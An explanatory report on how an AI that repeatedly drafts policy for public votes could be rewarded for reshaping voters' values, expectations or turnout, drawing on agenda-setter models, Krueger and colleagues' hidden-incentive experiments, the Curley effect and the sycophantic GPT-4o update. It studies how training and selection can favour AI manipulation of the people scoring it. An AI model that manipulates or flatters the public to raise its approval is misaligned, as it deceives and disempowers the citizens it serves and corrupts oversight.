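# Preference-shaping incentives for an AI that repeatedly proposes policy to the same public

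## An AI that drafts policy and a public that accepts or rejects it

Preference shaping means changing what people value or expect so that they more readily approve of what comes next. Parties, advertisers and churches have always done some of it. An AI system could also do this if it writes policy proposals, puts them to citizens for a vote, and learns from the results. Training pushes such a system towards behaviour that wins more approval, which it can do by writing proposals that suit the public better or by making the public easier to satisfy.

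An AI system, the drafter, writes a proposal, such as a toll on the road into a city, and citizens vote yes or no. Their only power is this veto, so they cannot amend the text or propose an alternative. If the proposal passes, it takes effect; otherwise the fallback policy, usually the existing law, stays in place. The proposal, the verdict and what follows from the verdict make up one round. The drafter then brings the same citizens another proposal, which may concern the toll again or a different subject, such as school meals. The drafter's approval reward is a score that depends on the verdicts, such as one point for each proposal that passes or the share of citizens who voted yes.

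### A single vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled one such round in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They studied local referendums in which an official, the agenda setter, offers voters one spending figure to take or leave. Each voter has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they lie from it. She votes yes if the proposal is at least as good for her as the fallback. In the simplest version of this "setter model", that means she accepts anything at least as close to her ideal as the fallback is. For example, a citizen whose ideal toll is €4 will accept anything up to €8 if the fallback is no toll, only €3 to €5 if the fallback is €3, and no change at all if the fallback is €4.

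The worse the fallback is for voters, then, the further a proposal can be from what they want and still pass. The setter in the 1978 model is someone like a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that will pass. If rejecting the proposal would leave schools with no funding, voters will approve far more than most of them would have chosen. Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a test, because state law there set each school district's fallback budget by a formula based on its spending in 1916. Districts that spent little in 1916 had low fallback budgets, so the model predicts that, other things equal, they would later spend more than other districts.

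Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's setter, an AI drafter rewarded for approval gains nothing by proposing an €8 toll instead of a €4 one if both would pass. The voting rule is the same, however. Acceptance depends on the proposal, the citizen's ideal and the fallback, so a proposer who needs more yes votes can write better proposals or try to change the ideal or the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal held the ideal and the fallback fixed. They considered a single vote, and in their model the law sets the fallback, so the setter can't change it.

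A setter who proposes policy repeatedly can change the fallback even if nobody's mind changes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes several proposals in a row. The winner of each vote becomes the fallback for the next, and the final winner takes effect. In the opening example, the setter ranks four policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and the legislature starts at z. One majority prefers y to z, another x to y, and another w to x. Over three votes the setter proposes y, then x, then w, and wins each time.

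Voters in this model look ahead and still approve the setter's proposals. In the first vote, approving y leads eventually to w, while rejecting it would leave the setter enough votes to reach x, and a majority prefers w to x. In the three-voter version of the example, all three voters rank w below the policy they started with.

The general theorem is that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point, provided that for every other policy there is some alternative that she and a majority both prefer. Standard models of politics almost always meet that condition once policies differ along three or more dimensions. The result also requires a known last round. Earlier work that Ali and colleagues discuss found that the setter has much less power when reconsideration can go on for ever. A toll that a city can reconsider every year looks more like the open-ended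 case, and an annual budget looks more like the one with a deadline.

The voters' preferences stay the same throughout. A long run of yes votes for an AI drafter could therefore come from a well-chosen order of proposals, so a claim of preference shaping needs evidence that the voters' preferences changed.

### Values, beliefs and expectations

Suppose a citizen votes against a €4 toll and later votes for it. Her factual beliefs may have changed, because she saw traffic counts from another city and concluded that the toll would take ten minutes off her commute. Or her factual beliefs may be the same, but her values, meaning what she wants for its own sake, may have changed. She may now care more about clean air on her street and less about driving cheaply.

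A third possibility is that she used to take free roads for granted and now regards €6 as the normal charge in a city like hers, so €4 looks lenient. In that case her expectations have changed, meaning what she thinks she will or could get. An expectation is also a belief, but it has a separate role because she judges offers against it.

A citizen's ideal point in the setter model reflects both her values and her beliefs, since the toll she prefers depends on what she cares about and what she thinks tolls do. Her vote also reflects her expectations, and a drafter rewarded for yes votes gets the same reward whichever of the three it changed to win her approval. Most people would welcome a drafter that corrected their false beliefs. A drafter that lied about the traffic counts would also get the reward, but the objection there is to deception. Preference shaping means changing values or expectations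 in ways that raise later approval, and people disagree much more about which of those changes are acceptable.

### How the score reaches the drafter

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The resulting mapping from situations to actions is called a "policy". *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual definition, a mapping that maximises the total reward a learner receives over the long run. Because this report also discusses government policy, such as tolls and budgets, "strategy" is a clearer word for the mapping.

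A good deal turns on what "the long run" covers. The horizon is the number of future rounds whose rewards count when training credits an action. With a horizon of H, the credit for what the drafter does in round t is

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+H)

where r(t) is the approval reward in round t. Myopic training sets H to zero, so that each action earns credit only from its own round. Many systems use a discount factor instead, which shrinks later rewards gradually, and a factor of zero comes to the same thing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, defined their myopic learners that way.

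In an example with invented numbers, a drafter that presents its toll plainly wins 60% of the vote and leaves the public's views unchanged, so the next proposal also wins 60%. If it instead fills the text with the message that driving into town is antisocial, it annoys some people and wins only 50% now, but it changes other people's minds, and the next proposal wins 75%. Myopic training, which counts only the current vote, favours the plain version by 60 to 50. Training that also counts the next vote favours the moralising version by a total of 125 to 120.

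### The argument

The worry about such a drafter rests on four premises.

1. Reward accumulates over rounds with the same public.
2. What the drafter does in one round changes what citizens accept later.
3. Some public within reach is easier to please, by more than the change costs.
4. Training, or selection among rival systems, credits the drafter with later approval.

Therefore reshaping the public earns the drafter reward.

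The argument holds even if the drafter has no malice and no plan. Krueger and colleagues made the general point that, for any system that learns from human feedback, one way to improve its performance is "to alter human preferences, making them easier to satisfy". They call the broader phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour.

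The premise that the same public votes again depends on whoever sets up the institution. The premise that one proposal affects how the public receives the next is an empirical claim about people. It would be surprising if this never happened, since human governments also change the citizens they answer to, but that doesn't establish how large the effect is.

The claim that changing people's preferences is easier than satisfying them looks the weakest. Values may change slowly, a moralizing proposal loses votes today, and giving people what they already want is often easy. But the AI can't always get a new proposal passed that way. Once the toll is at exactly the level a majority likes best, no further toll proposal can pass until something else changes.

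The claim about credit concerns machine learning. If it fails while the others hold, reshaping the public would still raise the drafter's score, but training would not teach the drafter to do it. The claim also covers selection because myopic training, which looks like the obvious way to make the claim fail, may not be enough. A developer might train every version of a drafter myopically and then, each year, keep whichever version had the best approval record. This yearly choice is an outer loop, a process that picks learners by their results over a longer period, and it can bring back the long horizon.

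### Drafting law with AI in 2026

AI already writes a fair amount of legislative text, but on behalf of people who put their own names to it. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that congressional staff and outside groups draft US bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that lawyers in the House office that prepares legislation now spend longer fixing these drafts than they would spend writing the bills from scratch.

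Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-generated prose and ran it on documents from the British and Swedish parliaments. When run on whole texts from the most recent period, it flagged 2.1% of British written statements and 6.5% of Swedish motions. It flagged at least one paragraph in about 15% of the statements and 9% of the motions. Some of those paragraphs are false alarms, since the paragraph test also flagged 2.4% of British statements from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The whole-text test produced almost no false alarms, however, and the researchers found no text in either country that disclosed AI use.

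Parliaments as institutions are also adopting AI. *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary figures from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world body of national parliaments, in which 88% of parliaments reported using AI. Rules are following more slowly. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document and gives fully automated documents no official standing. The European Parliament is preparing its own rules. Its president, Roberta Metsola, told members in November not to rely on AI when drafting laws, according to *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026).

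California may go further. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that State Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7 that would stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but any law in which AI had replaced human judgment would be invalid. Krell did not explain how anyone would determine whether this had happened. The amendment needs two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval.

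These examples involve drafting without a feedback loop, but the United Arab Emirates plans a partial one. A January 2026 government white paper describes AI-assisted drafting and real-time monitoring of each new law against defined metrics, with the results guiding later adjustments (Pinsent Masons, *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*). A minister has said that the model would also gather stakeholders' feedback on proposed laws and suggest improvements (Arab News, *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*). The process would repeatedly involve the same public, but the monitoring tracks what a law does, with no mention of how many citizens approve of it. Human legislators would still approve every regulation (UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*,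 2025).

As of December 2026, no deployed AI policy drafter is known to be rewarded for winning the same public's approval over successive rounds. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest example, a laboratory experiment in which groups of four people played an investment game. Players put coins into a common fund, the fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined how it was shared out. The researchers trained a reinforcement learner to design a rule that would win votes, using neural networks that imitated human players. Real players then tried its rule and a rival for ten rounds each before voting. The learner's rule won 66% of the vote against equal shares, 61% against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5% against one that paid them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they gave.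 It also beat human referees who had trained for the job and earned money for each vote.

So an AI can learn to write rules that win elections, at least small ones. But the experiment did not involve repeated proposals to the same public. Each group voted once, and the researchers took steps to keep participants from coming back, so the AI had no later vote in which to benefit from having influenced a group. Koster and colleagues also said that they did not support "AI government". The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a discussion group to endorse, is similar.

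The full arrangement exists mostly as a proposal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes research on systems that learn people's policy preferences and keep generating proposals until a large majority would agree. It also raises the possibility of ballots with hundreds of items and much more frequent votes. One risk it describes is that citizens who start to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions.

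## How a system can change the people it is scored on

The vote on a proposal depends on the proposal and on the people who judge it. Designers of machine-learning systems usually treat the people as fixed. For example, a news site might train a system to predict which stories its readers will click, assuming the readers stay the same whatever the system shows them. But the stories may change what readers like or drive some of them away, and the readers who remain may be easier to predict.

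The term auto-induced distributional shift, from Krueger and colleagues, covers only changes that the system causes. It excludes the shift in inputs when a crash predictor trained on summer driving is used on snowy roads, because the predictor didn't cause the snow. In practice, a system's influence mixes with other causes. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models systems that influence a population while it also drifts for unrelated reasons. Support for a toll might rise because of a drafter's proposals or because the city opened a new tram line, so rising approval is weak evidence that the drafter has changed anyone's views.

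Krueger and colleagues stress that such shifts are not bad in themselves. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicted don't happen, so the alarm changes its own data as its makers wanted. The makers of a news system do not want it to change its data by manipulating readers into being predictable. By that standard, a drafter whose cycle lanes led more people to cycle, and then to vote for more cycle lanes, has not obviously done anything wrong.

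### Who votes, and what voters want

A public can change because different people belong to it or because the same people come to want different things. Krueger and colleagues use the standard statistical terms, calling the first covariate shift and the second concept shift. If x is the person and y the response, covariate shift changes P(x), the mix of people, and concept shift changes P(y | x), the probability of each response from a given person.

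For a drafter, covariate shift means a change in who votes. High tolls may persuade families who depend on cars to move to the suburbs, and weekly ballots may wear out everyone except enthusiasts. Concept shift happens when a driver stays in the city, keeps voting, and comes to support a toll she once opposed. Preference shaping is a form of concept shift, but a drafter can also raise its approval through covariate shift, without changing anyone's mind.

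Suppose a city has 60 bus riders and 40 drivers, and 80% of the riders and 20% of the drivers vote for the drafter's transport proposals. The proposals win 56% of the vote. Then a harsh parking rule passes, and half the drivers move away. The city loses revenue and cuts bus services, so support among riders falls to 75%. The proposals now have 49 supporters instead of 56, but they win 61% of the vote because only 80 voters remain. The result would be the same if those 20 drivers stayed but stopped voting, unless the approval reward counted yes votes as a share of all registered citizens.

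*The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) argues that human politicians have used this strategy. The title refers to James Michael Curley, who won four terms as mayor of Boston between 1913 and the 1940s with the support of poor Irish voters. Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish districts, let the streets of wealthy Beacon Hill fall apart, and called Anglo-Saxons "a strange and stupid race". Many of them left. Boston's population grew by 19.5% between 1910 and 1950, while the country's grew by 63.9%.

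Glaeser and Shleifer define the Curley effect as increasing the relative size of one's political base through policies that reduce wealth. In their model, a leader taxes the opposing group and gives the money, minus what is wasted, to his own. He loses votes among the people who pay the tax, but some of them move away. He gains overall if voters are strongly loyal to their own group, people move readily in response to policy, and not too much of the money is wasted. His supporters may also end up poorer, since the departures can lower their wages and shrink the tax base.

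In the Curley model, a leader who expects to stay in power longer has more reason to choose the harmful policy, because people take years to move away and only a leader who will face later elections benefits. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore list term limits among the institutions that might weaken the effect. This result differs from economists' frequent argument that rulers who expect to stay in power for a long time will look after the population.

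Glaeser and Shleifer's historical evidence is suggestive. Coleman Young became Detroit's first Black mayor in 1973, winning by four percentage points, and never had such a close race again. The Black share of the city's population rose from 43.7% to 75.7% between 1970 and 1990. But they say they can't be sure Young meant to drive white residents out, and they note that the suburbs were growing and the car industry was declining. The intent is plainer in Zimbabwe, where President Robert Mugabe said that white citizens were free to go and offered to show them the exit.

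The Boston case has its own problems. Trams and cars were drawing richer people to the suburbs anyway, and Curley lost at least five mayoral elections, including those of 1949 and 1951, when most of the old Protestant elite had already left. Geography probably matters too. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that New York's mayors of the period didn't copy him partly because their city covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, which made it much harder to push people beyond its borders. A drafter for a whole country would find emigration even harder to exploit, but it could still exploit turnout.

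### When a learner acts on an incentive

Curley could see that a more Irish Boston would suit him. A trained system can change the people it is scored on without understanding that this would help it, but only if its training somehow favours that behaviour. Training may not favour the behaviour even when it would raise the system's score, so Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued.

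An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. In the earlier toll example, the message that driving into town is antisocial lowers the drafter's score by 10 points in the current vote and raises it by 15 in the next. This is a net gain of 5 points over two votes, so an incentive to moralise is present over that period, however the drafter is trained.

An incentive for a behaviour is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience. Otherwise it is hidden. Myopic training normally hides the incentive to moralise, but training that also credits the next vote reveals it.

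An incentive is pursued if the learner acts on it. Suppose a drafter has a revealed incentive to include a message that shifts voters' preferences. After a dozen votes, it might still write plain proposals, because scandals and fuel prices have affected the results more than the message has. After several hundred votes, it might put the message in every proposal.

A drafter that has never tried to reshape its public might therefore have a hidden incentive, or it might have a revealed incentive but too little experience to act on it. More data would change its behaviour only in the second case.

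Hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, so a drafter with no incentive to change minds may still change some, for instance by making a good argument. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than giving a system an incentive to keep people's preferences as they are, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

### Two small tests

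To find out which training methods hide the incentive, the researchers built problems simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed. They presented an early version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a machine-learning safety workshop in 2019 and published the full experiments the following year.

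In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, and its penalty is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner's second guess is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore make the next round easier by guessing just over 0.5, which adds about 0.25 to its average penalty now but removes the first number's variance from the next round's penalty.

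An ordinary learner, which adjusts its guesses slightly after each round, passed the test by settling near zero. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as how fast each one learns. Large populations trained this way often failed the test, even though the penalty was the same.

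The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that always defects averages −½, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers hoped not to see cooperation, because it means giving up reward now to improve conditions later. The moralising toll proposal has the same structure.

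Each learner's own training was myopic, with a discount factor of zero. The learners defected as intended without an outer loop, but many of them cooperated when population-based training served as the outer loop.

One reason is that an outer loop can reward learners for results over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues isolated this effect by replacing the outer loop with one that added up the reward over each interval. The learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round.

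Population-based training produced cooperation even when its outer loop compared learners after every round, on that round's reward alone. This happens because learners tend to repeat their actions, so one that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too and probably starts in a better position. Suppose one member of a cooperating population starts to defect. It scores ½ in its first round, and the outer loop copies it. In the next round it scores −½ while the cooperators score 0, and the outer loop overwrites it. A city that chose between drafters based on one recent vote could also end up selecting for influence over the public, because the vote would partly reflect how each drafter had already changed its public.

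Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner, and with shorter intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

Some myopic learners cooperated without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action brings and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. With a discount factor of zero and random actions 10% of the time, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that mostly cooperates gets most of its evidence about cooperation from rounds that followed cooperation, so its estimate for the present move includes some of the benefit of the previous one, and the two actions can look equally good.

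This failure was harder to produce than three failures in five runs would suggest. Ten learners failed in a larger set of 30 runs that included the first five. The researchers also contrived the start of every run, giving the learner an invented memory of defecting with a bad result and fixing its starting position as if it had just cooperated. Without that start, the learners always ended up defecting. Even so, the result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

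### A simulated news site

The researchers also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In each step, a reader visits, the system picks an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on something. Seeing the top article always increases that type of reader's interest in similar articles (concept shift). It also makes those readers more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them (covariate shift). Both shifts are built into the simulation, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would increase them.

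Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which selected learners for how accurately they predicted clicks. With this training, accuracy improved faster, the readership and its interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. In a typical run, a single type of reader dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

More accurate systems might simply cause more change, so the researchers also compared systems of equal accuracy. The outer loop increased the shift only among systems that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among those below that level. If drafters behaved similarly, a trial of a weak one could look reassuring but provide little evidence about its stronger successors.

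The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so if a learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and Q-learning passed every time. One exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

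In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the copies of the site drift apart, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Real cities could have this problem from the start, since they already differ.

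### Ten drafters and a choice every term

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a drafter, each on the current vote only, and licenses them to ten similar cities for a term of ten votes. Eight write plain proposals and win 60% of each vote. The other two, through chance differences in training, include the message that driving into town is antisocial. They win 50% of the first vote. In each later vote they gain 15 points from the previous message and lose 10 from the new one, so they win 65%, which brings their average over the term to 63.5%.

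At the end of the term, the company replaces two of the lowest-scoring versions with copies of the two highest-scoring. Four cities now have moralising drafters, and after three more terms all ten do. During training, the company never gave any version credit for a later vote. City councils could also create an outer loop by renewing contracts with drafters that have good approval records and otherwise buying whichever drafter worked in a neighbouring city.

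Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, provides a way to break down such a result. The paper studies live tests of chatbots, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Each version's answers influence what its users ask next, so the versions receive different requests. Li divides the difference in results between two versions into a performance effect, which is how they compare on the requests that the old version receives, and a composition effect, which comes from the change in requests.

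The drafters' scores can be split the same way. A moralising drafter does 10 points worse than a plain drafter when it faces the public that the plain drafter leaves behind. The change it makes to the public adds 15 points in nine votes out of ten, or 13.5 points on average across all votes. The moralising drafter therefore wins the contest by 3.5 points, even though its proposals are less popular with the public the plain drafter leaves behind.

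Choosing between systems by their live results can also favor the worse one. In Li's main example, two chatbots each succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the newer one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the older one on 30%. The newer chatbot's excellent early answers encourage people to bring it harder problems, so over two turns it scores 81% while the older one scores 87%. A drafter whose good policies led citizens to ask for more could lose its contract in the same way.

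Selection would be noisier than in the ten-city example, because real cities would differ by much more than 3.5 points for reasons unrelated to their drafters. Comparing ten versions once a term also means a small population and a long interval, the conditions under which Krueger and colleagues' outer loop had least effect. If myopic training continued during the term, it would push the moralising versions back towards plain proposals, since dropping the message gains 10 points immediately. The danger grows with more versions, more frequent comparisons and a larger gain from a changed public.

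### Outer loops in use

AI companies already select chatbots on how users behave over days or weeks. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, narrowed them down with tests of intelligence and safety, and tried a handful on users. People preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. A team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that this version flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway in April 2025 but, after complaints, decided within days to withdraw it. OpenAI wrote in its account of the review that its offline evaluations "generally looked good" and that the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

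In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a sensible response to flattery that people enjoy at first and later regret, but it also lengthens the period over which the system is scored. An AI drafting policy under this measure would score worse if voters found out it had misled them, but better if it made them satisfied with less.

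Meta has used a more regular cycle to develop chat models for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It repeatedly collected data from conversations, trained new models and picked the best for release. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 generations of these models. In week-long trials with the public, seven of the eight released models increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of its depth. Better conversation could explain all of these increases, but so could a change in the users, and engagement figures alone can't distinguish between the two.

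Retraining can change a public even if nobody compares rival versions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a model that repeatedly offers users several outputs and trains on the ones they pick. They assumed that users' preferences also move a little towards whatever the model now produces. An output with a large enough head start then takes over completely, and users come to prefer it, which the researchers call "winner lock-in". This happens even though no step rewards the model for its effect on later rounds. The winner need not be an easy way to satisfy people, because an early lead is enough. Mixing enough data from a fixed outside source into each round removes the lock-in and leads to the same outcome from any starting point.

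Experiments with language models suggest that retraining a model on its own outputs amplifies its traits less often than this theory might imply. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism and repeatedly trained them on their own outputs. The traits usually persisted or faded. In one set of 270 runs using free-form documents, only 12 amplified the trait. Amplification became reliable when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's outputs and carried its weights over from one cycle to the next. It mostly disappeared when they restarted every cycle from the original model. These experiments had no human users whose preferences could drift, so they tested only the model's half of the loop. In that half, a developer who keeps updating the same drafter runs a greater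 risk of amplifying its traits than one who starts each new version from the same original.

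## When reshaping the public pays better than pleasing it

An AI that needs public approval for its policies could simply propose what people already want, so it is easy to doubt that it could gain more by changing what they want.

Much of the theory of party competition, in the tradition that Anthony Downs began in 1957, assumes that voters have fixed preferences and that parties move towards them to win. But the political scientist Hugh Ward quotes Downs as writing that parties "will also attempt to move voters towards their own location". According to Ward, later theorists mostly neglected this possibility, and many doubt the evidence for it. Stubager (2003), in *Preference-shaping*, gives the doubters some support. He tested whether Britain's Conservative governments of 1979–92 had changed the electorate's views on economic policy by selling council houses and shares in privatised companies,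 and found little sign that they had.

Stubager's test concerns whether parties can move voters. Whether it would pay to move them is a separate matter, and Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, worked out part of the answer for firms that predict what their users will do. They split the error that a new system makes after its release into two parts:

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

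Here θ is the new system, φ is the one now in use, and R(φ, θ) is the error θ makes on the public as shaped by φ. The first term is the new system's error on today's public. The bracketed term is the change in error caused by the public's response to the new system. Ordinary learning reduces only the first term, while a firm that steers its users also tries to reduce the bracketed term.

A firm's "performative power" is the largest average change it could cause in its users with any system available to it. If that power is small, the bracket is small too, and the firm can do little better than learn what people are like now. The objection therefore holds for a drafter with little influence. But the result only puts an upper limit on what steering can gain, so even a very influential drafter would gain nothing from it if every public it could create were as hard to please as the present one.

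Hardt and colleagues also found that competition reduces this power. In their model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes can end up with none, because users can leave. Citizens can't easily do that, since a city has one set of laws.

### A bus budget that no proposal can improve

Suppose a city spends €50 million a year on buses and will keep doing so unless citizens approve a change. Of its 100 citizens, 30 want to spend €20 million, 40 want €50 million and 30 want €80 million. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, each citizen votes for a proposed budget if it is at least as close to the amount she wants as the current budget is.

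No change can win more than 30 votes, however well the drafter understands the public. Any change loses the 40 who are content, and an increase also loses the 30 who want less, while a cut also loses the 30 who want more.

Now suppose the middle group comes to want €70 million. A proposal for €70 million wins 70 votes, because the citizens who want €80 million also prefer it to €50 million. Once it takes effect, it becomes the new fallback and the middle group is content again. No new proposal can then win more than 30 votes, as before, because an increase would win only the 30 citizens who want €80 million and a cut only the 30 who want €20 million.

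Giving people what they want therefore uses up their willingness to approve further change. A drafter could make that willingness last longer by raising the budget €2 million at a time, which would win 70 votes in each of ten rounds. After that, it would need new subjects, outside events that upset the balance, or another change in what people want.

The example depends on a fallback that already suits the middle group. If the bus budget fell to zero when a proposal was rejected, a proposal for €30 million would win all 100 votes, and the drafter would not need to change anyone's preferences. The incentive to reshape the public should be weakest where rejecting a proposal hurts nearly everyone.

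The advantage of reshaping the public also depends on the city voting on one issue at a time. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of their paper on legislatures, shows how a setter can regain her power over a sequence of votes when a question has only one or two dimensions. She can bundle the question with others, even settled ones, or attach payments to her proposals. If she can offer payments and a simple majority decides each vote, three rounds are enough. In equilibrium she doesn't pay anyone, because being able to offer payments is what gives her the power.

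A drafter that has to get one particular budget passed might therefore do better by packaging it well than by changing what people want. Packaging is less useful to a drafter that is rewarded for the share of citizens who approve, since an agenda setter can win with only bare majorities.

### What makes a public easy to please

Agreement among citizens helps a proposal win votes. Suppose costs rise, so the city's €50 million now buys only what €45 million used to. In the original, divided city, a proposal to restore the old level of service wins 70 votes, because 30 people wanted less service anyway. If all 100 citizens had wanted the old level, the same proposal would have won 100 votes.

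Voters can be predictable without agreeing, as they are in the divided city. Suppose instead that the middle group is equally likely to want €30 million or €70 million each year, and that the drafter has to write its proposal before it knows which. With a fallback of €50 million, a proposal for either amount wins 70 votes if the guess is right and 30 if it is wrong, or 50 on average. If the middle group always wanted €70 million, the drafter could win 70 votes every time. Hardt and colleagues describe a commercial equivalent, in which a video platform rewards creators for consistency so that it can predict their audiences better.

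A public is also easier to please if it wants things that are easy to supply. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates this with Overcooked, a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys only handling onions gets three enjoyable tasks per soup, while one who enjoys only delivering plates gets one. Players also come to like the tasks they do more often. A robot rewarded for the player's enjoyment could therefore increase its reward by blocking the plates until a player who prefers them gives up, starts delivering onions and learns to prefer onions instead.

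Carroll and colleagues reasoned through this case without testing it on players, but the same pattern applies to cities. A city may be unable to afford the metro its citizens want but able to add a few bus routes every year. Citizens who came to prefer buses would have more proposals to approve.

The remaining feature is low standards. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially gives a system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. Once it has influenced her, she gives 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but she scores both options higher after being influenced. Over three rounds, a system that does nothing collects 15 points, while one that influences her twice and then stops collects 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

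Lower standards among citizens help a drafter most when citizens rate proposals on a scale. In a referendum, a yes vote counts the same whether the voter is delighted or barely willing, so lower standards help only when they change a no to a yes.

Similar incentives appear elsewhere in machine learning. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that recommender systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. Such a system may steer the learning towards a goal that is easier to achieve. The paper calls a learning process that rules this out "unriggable".

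### Different rewards, different publics

The kind of public a drafter would gain from creating depends on how its reward works. If the reward is the share of citizens who vote yes, the best public for the drafter is one that agrees and stays that way. In the city with rising costs, a uniform public gives the drafter 100 votes and a divided one gives it 70. The drafter still needs something to put to the vote, so a contented public benefits it only if laws regularly need renewal or repair.

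Suppose 100 citizens vote on each proposal, and the AI gets one point for each proposal that passes. A proposal with 51 votes then gets the same reward as one with 100, so the AI gains nothing by persuading the other 49 citizens. It does gain from keeping a majority slightly dissatisfied, so that they always want a little more than they have, which is the opposite of what most people would expect from a system trained on approval.

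The public that suits the drafter best is different again if someone else decides what the drafter must propose. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support in every period for one of two policies, and events it can't foresee determine which one. The elite can pay to shift opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more. If opinion is evenly split, it can enact whichever policy it needs. A drafter that writes whatever bills the government requests, and earns a point for each one that passes, would be in much the same position.

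Suppose the drafter gains 1 point for passing the right bill and loses 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9 points for shifting opinion by 10, 20 or 30 percentage points. Today the government wants road building, which 80% of citizens support. Next year it is equally likely to want road building or road closures. If the drafter does nothing now, it has a 50% chance of having to shift opinion by 30 percentage points next year, an expected loss of 0.45. If it reduces support for road building to 70% now, it loses 0.1 immediately and an expected 0.2 next year, a total of 0.3. The drafter therefore does better by undermining a policy that is popular and that the government currently wants.

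Kunievsky proves that a single elite's best move always either leaves opinion where it is or brings it closer to an even split. In his numerical solutions, the pull toward an even split is stronger when persuasion takes fewer resources and when the elite cares more about the future. The model is not based on data, and it assumes that the elite can move opinion exactly as far as it likes and that opinion then stays there.

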